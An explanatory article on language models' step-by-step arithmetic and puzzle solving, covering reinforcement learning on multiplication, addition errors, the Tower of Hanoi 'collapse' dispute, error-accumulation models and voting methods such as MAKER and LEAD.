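Large language models mostly improved at long multiplication by writing out the steps. Reinforcement learning helps partly because it can amplify a method the model has already learned but seldom uses. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with small transformers trained from scratch to multiply two four-, five- or seven-digit numbers. The models learned quickly when every training example included the full working, but when only 10% or 25% did, accuracy stayed near zero if the model always chose its most likely next token.

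Yet some of these models had learned the long method. When the team sampled answers at random, so that less likely continuations also appeared, accuracy sometimes jumped to about the share of examples with working. Suppose a model writes correct working in a fraction q of its attempts and otherwise guesses the product of two n-digit numbers, with a chance of about 10⁻²ⁿ of being right. If training then keeps only the correct attempts, the share that contains working is

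q / (q + (1 − q)·10⁻²ⁿ)

which is practically 1 even when q is small. Rewarding correct answers therefore teaches the model to write out its working. In most settings, reinforcement learning took accuracy from near zero to about 100%. It failed for seven-digit numbers with 10% worked examples, where the model had never learned the long method in the first place and there was nothing to amplify.

### Large models without tools

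In an interview with the University of Waterloo, Yuntian Deng said that GPT-4o still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers, as GPT-4 had in 2023, while the reasoning model o1 began to struggle beyond nine digits. He considered o1 a notable improvement but its limit still a major flaw, because a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily multiply ten-digit ones.

Kreitner and colleagues measured what the written reasoning contributes. They gave eight large models 500 multiplication problems with positive and negative numbers, including decimals, of up to 15 significant digits. An answer had to match the correct one in its first 15 significant digits. These are some of the results:

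| Model | Reasoning | Exactly right | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | maximal | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| GPT-5 | minimal | 14.2% | 21 |
| GPT OSS 120B | maximal | 87.2% | 1,820 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | maximal | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | none | 20.2% | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | maximal | 42.2% | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | minimal | 20.6% | 101 |

Reasoning improved every model in the table that the team tested with and without it, but its length alone doesn't explain the scores, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote more than GPT-5 and was right less than half as often. The prompts forbade calculators and code. The visible reasoning was consistent with that, but Kreitner and colleagues could not check whether the commercial models used hidden tools, so they treat those scores as upper bounds. The percentages are not comparable with Deng's digit counts, because many of the 500 problems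 pair a long number with a short one.

Models have also improved at multiplying without written steps, at least up to four digits. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, asked 13 models to multiply 1,000 pairs of four-digit integers, with ten solved examples in the prompt and an instruction to answer immediately. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3%, GPT-5.5 98.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 71.8% and GPT-5.2 33.2%. The two GPT scores may be too high. The team could not fully prevent those models from writing out steps and discarded the answers in which they did, which could have left an easier set of problems. Qwen3.5-397B's score also depended on the setup, and was 90.6% on the same problems when the team ran the model on its own machines.

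These results show that some large models can now multiply four-digit numbers without a chain of thought, which a 12-layer transformer could not learn to do from 80,800 questions and answers. But Baherwani and colleagues state that five-digit multiplication was still beyond frontier models without a chain of thought in mid-2026. The much smaller BitTokens model multiplies longer numbers in a single pass, so the limit probably reflects how companies train general-purpose models and split numbers into tokens, not what a transformer can represent.

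*LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal check, tests newer models on seven fixed products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, with five attempts at each. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10.

The perfect scores make the improvement look larger than it is. No model solved the nine-digit problem in May 2025, but JavaScript had rounded the product in the answer key, so an exact answer would not have matched it. One nine-digit factor also has its digits in descending order and the other in ascending order, which makes the pair likely to appear in training data. The check doesn't specify the reasoning or tool settings, so it can't show whether the models did the arithmetic unaided.

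### What code execution fixes

Even addition is not fully reliable in large models that cannot run code. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked large models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, to add two numbers of equal length, with 100 problems for every length from 1 to 100 digits. They asked for just the answer and accepted any response that contained the correct sum. Without code execution, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

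Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. One was misalignment, in which the model adds digits from different columns. GPT-5 did this less often when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so other lengths leave a shorter group at the end.

The other common mistake is the close carry, in which the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Bie and colleagues selected problems with exactly 15 such borderline columns and tested whether the formula for independent errors holds when only those columns count as steps. The formula often predicted where the first mistake occurred, a pattern that would be hidden if every step were counted as equally risky. However, several models did better than expected at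 the last borderline column.

Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution largely avoided both problems because it usually wrote a short Python program to calculate the sum. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result. Code execution is the obvious solution for someone who needs the right total.

But with code execution, Python does the carrying. The model has to recognize that it needs to calculate, enter the numbers correctly and copy the output, and Tsilivis and colleagues point out that transformers copy well. The score therefore measures how reliably the model uses Python as a calculator, and a transformer could score highly even if it couldn't add two long numbers itself.

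## 2025–2026: Tower of Hanoi, the dispute over collapse, and the repair of errors

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed as Tower of Hanoi puzzles grew larger. They did not let the models run code, which can solve the puzzle in a few lines, because they wanted to test how far the models could get by reasoning in text. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the models failed to reason, ran out of space for their output, or made an error somewhere in a long list of moves.

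### What Apple measured

The team used three puzzles besides the Tower of Hanoi. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers must swap sides along a row with one empty cell. Checkers move only forwards, either by sliding into the empty cell or by jumping into it over one checker of the other colour. The swap takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. Blocks World is the block-stacking task that Kambhampati's group had used.

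Most of the comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and between DeepSeek-R1 and the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. Each answer could run to 64,000 tokens. The team analysed 25 answers per puzzle size, leaving out those that ignored the requested format. A single illegal move made an answer wrong. For NeurIPS, Shojaee and colleagues added a third pair, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B.

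On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed almost every time on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect at five disks and collapsed at eight. The reasoning models thought more as the puzzles grew, but when accuracy was about to collapse they began to think less, although they had most of their token budget left.

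Shojaee and colleagues also put a recursive solution in the prompt, as pseudocode, and the models still failed at about the same number of disks. Since following a procedure should be easier than finding one, the team concluded that the models have trouble executing logical steps. Critics replied that the models already knew this famous recursion, so supplying it added nothing. The team repeated the test with Checkers Jumping and again saw no gain. However, the pseudocode for Checkers Jumping is a backtracking search, which tries moves and goes back when it gets stuck. A model that followed it faithfully would have to explore many dead ends, so the test does not isolate the execution of a known solution.

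The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, took the results as support for an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalize within the range of their training data and break down outside it. He conceded that many people also fail at eight disks, but argued that people invented computers to do such tedious work reliably, and that human failures don't excuse those of a machine with gigabytes of memory.

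### Output limits, impossible puzzles and a program for 15 disks

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025). Its first version listed Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, as lead author under the name "C. Opus", ahead of Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. A later version dropped the model from the author list and corrected an important calculation.

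That calculation concerned output limits. The first version assumed that a model must rewrite the whole sequence of moves at every step, at five tokens per move, which gives about 5(2ⁿ − 1)² tokens for n disks. It concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 would reach their output limits at seven or eight disks, where Apple saw the collapse. But Apple's prompt asked for a complete list with each proposed solution, not with each move. At five tokens per move, one list takes about 1,300 tokens for eight disks and about 20,000 for 12. The corrected version puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks, well beyond the point of collapse.

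Opus and Lawsen also pointed to a replication on Twitter in which a model stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some failures, and perhaps some of the drop in thinking, but it does not explain the illegal moves, because a model that only cut its list short would not have made any. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks, and around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten.

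Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output limit directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had just reached, and ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks. Although each answer was short, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks on. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks. In most trials they made only legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal, which looks more like a failure of planning than an error in execution.

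The objection about River Crossing was correct. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had tested six and more and counted every answer as a failure. They removed those cases but replied that the models they tested had mostly collapsed by three pairs, which is solvable in 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong there by the fourth crossing, even though it could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. They suspected the reason was that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. Opus and Lawsen suggested instead that River Crossing needs search, while each Hanoi move needs almost no decision.

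Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on solvable River Crossing puzzles. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that it had little trouble with a boat for two, the version on which the models Apple tested had failed, so that failure was not common to all reasoning models of the time. It also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. With a boat that size, a simple routine works for any number of pairs. Two pairs cross, one pair returns, and these steps repeat until everyone is across. Actors always travel with their own agents, so nobody breaks the rule. The routine takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, so the result is good evidence of steady execution but little evidence of search ability. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where no such routine is available.

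In their last test, Opus and Lawsen asked models for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Opus and Lawsen give no scores and acknowledge that they ran too few trials for a strong statistical result. The test shows that the models could write down the algorithm, but it is a textbook exercise that they had probably seen many times. The Lua interpreter makes the 32,767 moves, so the test doesn't show whether a model can carry out those steps itself, which is the question in the dispute over collapse.

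### Does a small error rate explain the collapse?

Accuracy in Apple's tests fell faster than the formula pˢ predicts. According to Marcus, who read the values off Apple's graph, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored just under 80% with seven disks and almost zero with eight. Eight disks need about twice as many moves as seven, so at a constant error rate per move, the second score should have been roughly the square of the first, a little under 64%. The error rate per move must therefore have risen with the size of the puzzle or the length of the answer.

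Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the collapse. Language models normally choose each token at random, in proportion to its estimated probability. With this randomness switched off, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks, whereas with sampling it still scored 18.2% at eight and collapsed at nine. Sampling therefore did not cause the failure. But the comparison is weak because each number of disks has only one starting position, so a model that always picks the likeliest token should give practically the same answer every time.

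Switching off sampling also doesn't fix any errors in the model's internal calculations, which Raju and Netrapalli blame for its failures. At each step of a simple procedure, attention should pick out a few relevant tokens, such as two digits and a carry, but they argue that it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. These contributions add up as the text gets longer, until they are large enough to produce a wrong token.

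They reject pˢ because it fits their data badly, and because the errors at different steps are not independent. The same slightly wrong attention weights operate throughout an answer, so a run that is vulnerable at one step tends to be vulnerable at others. Instead of giving each step its own chance of failure, they model the largest error in the whole answer. They assume that it is normally distributed in q directions and that its typical size grows in proportion to the length of the task, c. A second parameter, r, measures the noise. The general formula uses the incomplete gamma function, but for q = 2 it reduces to

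accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

With r = 0.0001, this gives a very different curve from a constant error rate chosen to match it at 50 steps:

| Steps | Accumulating noise | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 96% |
| 200 | 22% | 93% |
| 400 | 6% | 86% |

Accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks, then drops steeply as tasks get longer. Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. The tasks included reversing lists, multiplying a long number by 7,869, and the dynamic programming problem from *Faith and Fate*. They fitted q and r separately for each model and task, and the formula matched the results well in almost every case.

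For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorized solution would be useless, and gave the models a simple rule for which disk to move at each step. When the move's number is written in binary, the position of its last 1, counted from the right, gives the disk. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. Since the models had the rule, the collapse cannot come from a failure to find the solution.

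The decline could still come from a failure to follow the rule consistently, as Apple's team inferred from its own test with a supplied algorithm. The formula's good fit does not rule this out, because with two adjustable numbers for each curve it can match many kinds of steep decline, and Raju and Netrapalli did not measure attention inside the models. Their data also do not establish how the noise accumulates, because a version of the formula in which errors at different tokens are uncorrelated fits equally well on average. They preferred the correlated version because its values of q were easier to interpret.

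The formula failed completely only on plain addition, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors followed no regular curve. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they told it to work digit by digit, its results fitted the formula. Switching methods is much closer to the inconsistent reasoning that Apple described than to accumulating noise, so models probably have both problems.

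A prompt designed to help the model find the right digits provides better support for the attention explanation. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that 47 becomes 4x + 7 and every digit has a label for its place. Flash then multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The polynomial format also spells out the steps more fully, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

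All these tests used models from 2025, and the point of collapse moves as models improve. Frontier models evaluated by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote valid Blocksworld plans longer than the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi solution, so models can evidently now write solutions of that length, at least in Blocksworld.

### A million moves by voting

The 20-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,048,575 moves, and even a very good model would almost certainly make a mistake over that many moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved it without a mistake by having their system, MAKER, start a fresh model call for each move. Each prompt contains the current position, the previous move and the non-recursive rule, which alternates between moving the smallest disk and making the only other legal move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position,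 and the program puts both into the next prompt.

Several calls vote on each step, and voting continues until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose a call is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to the same rival, which is the worst case. The correct answer then wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ), and the chance of getting all s steps right is

P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

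With a 1% error rate, (1 − p)/p is 1/99. With a lead of three, a wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 steps, or 1.08 times per puzzle on average, so the chance of a flawless run is about 34%. With a lead of four, a wrong answer wins once in 96 million steps, and the chance of a flawless run rises to 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which keeps the amount of computation manageable.

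For the actual run, the team used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model from OpenAI. Its error rate was around one in 1,000, low enough for a lead of three to suffice. The program also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that confused answers tended to be long, and that errors rose sharply beyond about 700 tokens.

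Some steps were much harder than average. At step 10,241, disk 13 stood alone on one peg, and the correct move was to put disk 2 on top of it. In several calls, the model instead read another peg's list from the wrong end, mistook the bottom disk, number 14, for the top one, and moved disk 13 onto it. The correct answer needed 18 rounds of voting to win. The formula assumes the same error rate at every step, so it underestimates the chance of error at steps like this one.

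The surrounding program stores the position, counts the votes, stops after the right number of moves and rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. The researchers supplied the two-line rule and divided the task into steps, and the model applies the rule to the position it is given. MAKER therefore shows that a language model can be a dependable part of a long computation, but doesn't show that the model can run the computation alone.

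The experiment still helps to explain Apple's result. In preliminary tests of single steps, error rates stayed about the same as disks were added, and o3-mini, which had collapsed in Apple's tests, had the lowest rate of the proprietary models. The failures in Apple's tests thus seem to come from doing many steps in one answer, not from positions with more disks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had still failed in the Spanish experiment when its answers were short, probably because it had to work out a way forward from each new position, whereas MAKER's prompts supplied the rule.

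Meyerson and colleagues also tried a more general version of their method on multiplication. In this version, the model proposes how to split each problem and then votes on the proposals. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved all the five-digit by five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This version relies less on a human plan, but the multiplication problems are far shorter than the million-move puzzle.

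### Where voting fails

Voting helps only if the correct answer is the most common one. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, MAKER's formula gives the correct answer a 23% chance of winning when the winner needs a three-vote lead. Requiring a ten-vote lead lowers that chance to under 2%.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping. They gave the models a strategy that always leads to a solution and, as in MAKER, used a separate call for each step. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any step. In Checkers Jumping, it was almost always right on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few. With voting, where an answer needed a three-vote lead, it solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers of each colour, 16% with 12 and none with 13, which takes only 195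 moves.

On these steps, the model usually chooses a correct move but miscopies the board, dropping a checker from a long row of identical ones. GPT-5.2 tended to add one instead. Hanoi disks are easier to track because each has its own number, and Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, though they did not test this. The hard steps differ from model to model, so the puzzle alone does not determine them, and voting across different models might correct a mistake that one model keeps repeating.

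LEAD, their own remedy, gives the model slightly more context. It first prompts the model for a single step several times and accepts the answer if all the answers match. If they differ, it prompts for the next eight steps, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then takes a vote on the step. The model may get a step wrong when it comes first in an answer but right when the answer starts from an earlier position.

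With LEAD, o4-mini solved 100% of puzzles with 11 checkers of each colour, 56% with 12 and 76% with 13. The overlapping starting points mattered most, since without them the score at 13 fell to zero, while without the extra steps ahead it fell to 28%. LEAD looks ahead only when the first calls disagree, so it misses errors that all of them share. On some steps of the largest puzzles, all the first calls to GPT-5.2 and a Qwen model often gave the same wrong answer, and Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of calls to 70 to expose a disagreement. LEAD also uses more tokens than ordinary voting. For the 195 moves with 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million with ordinary voting.
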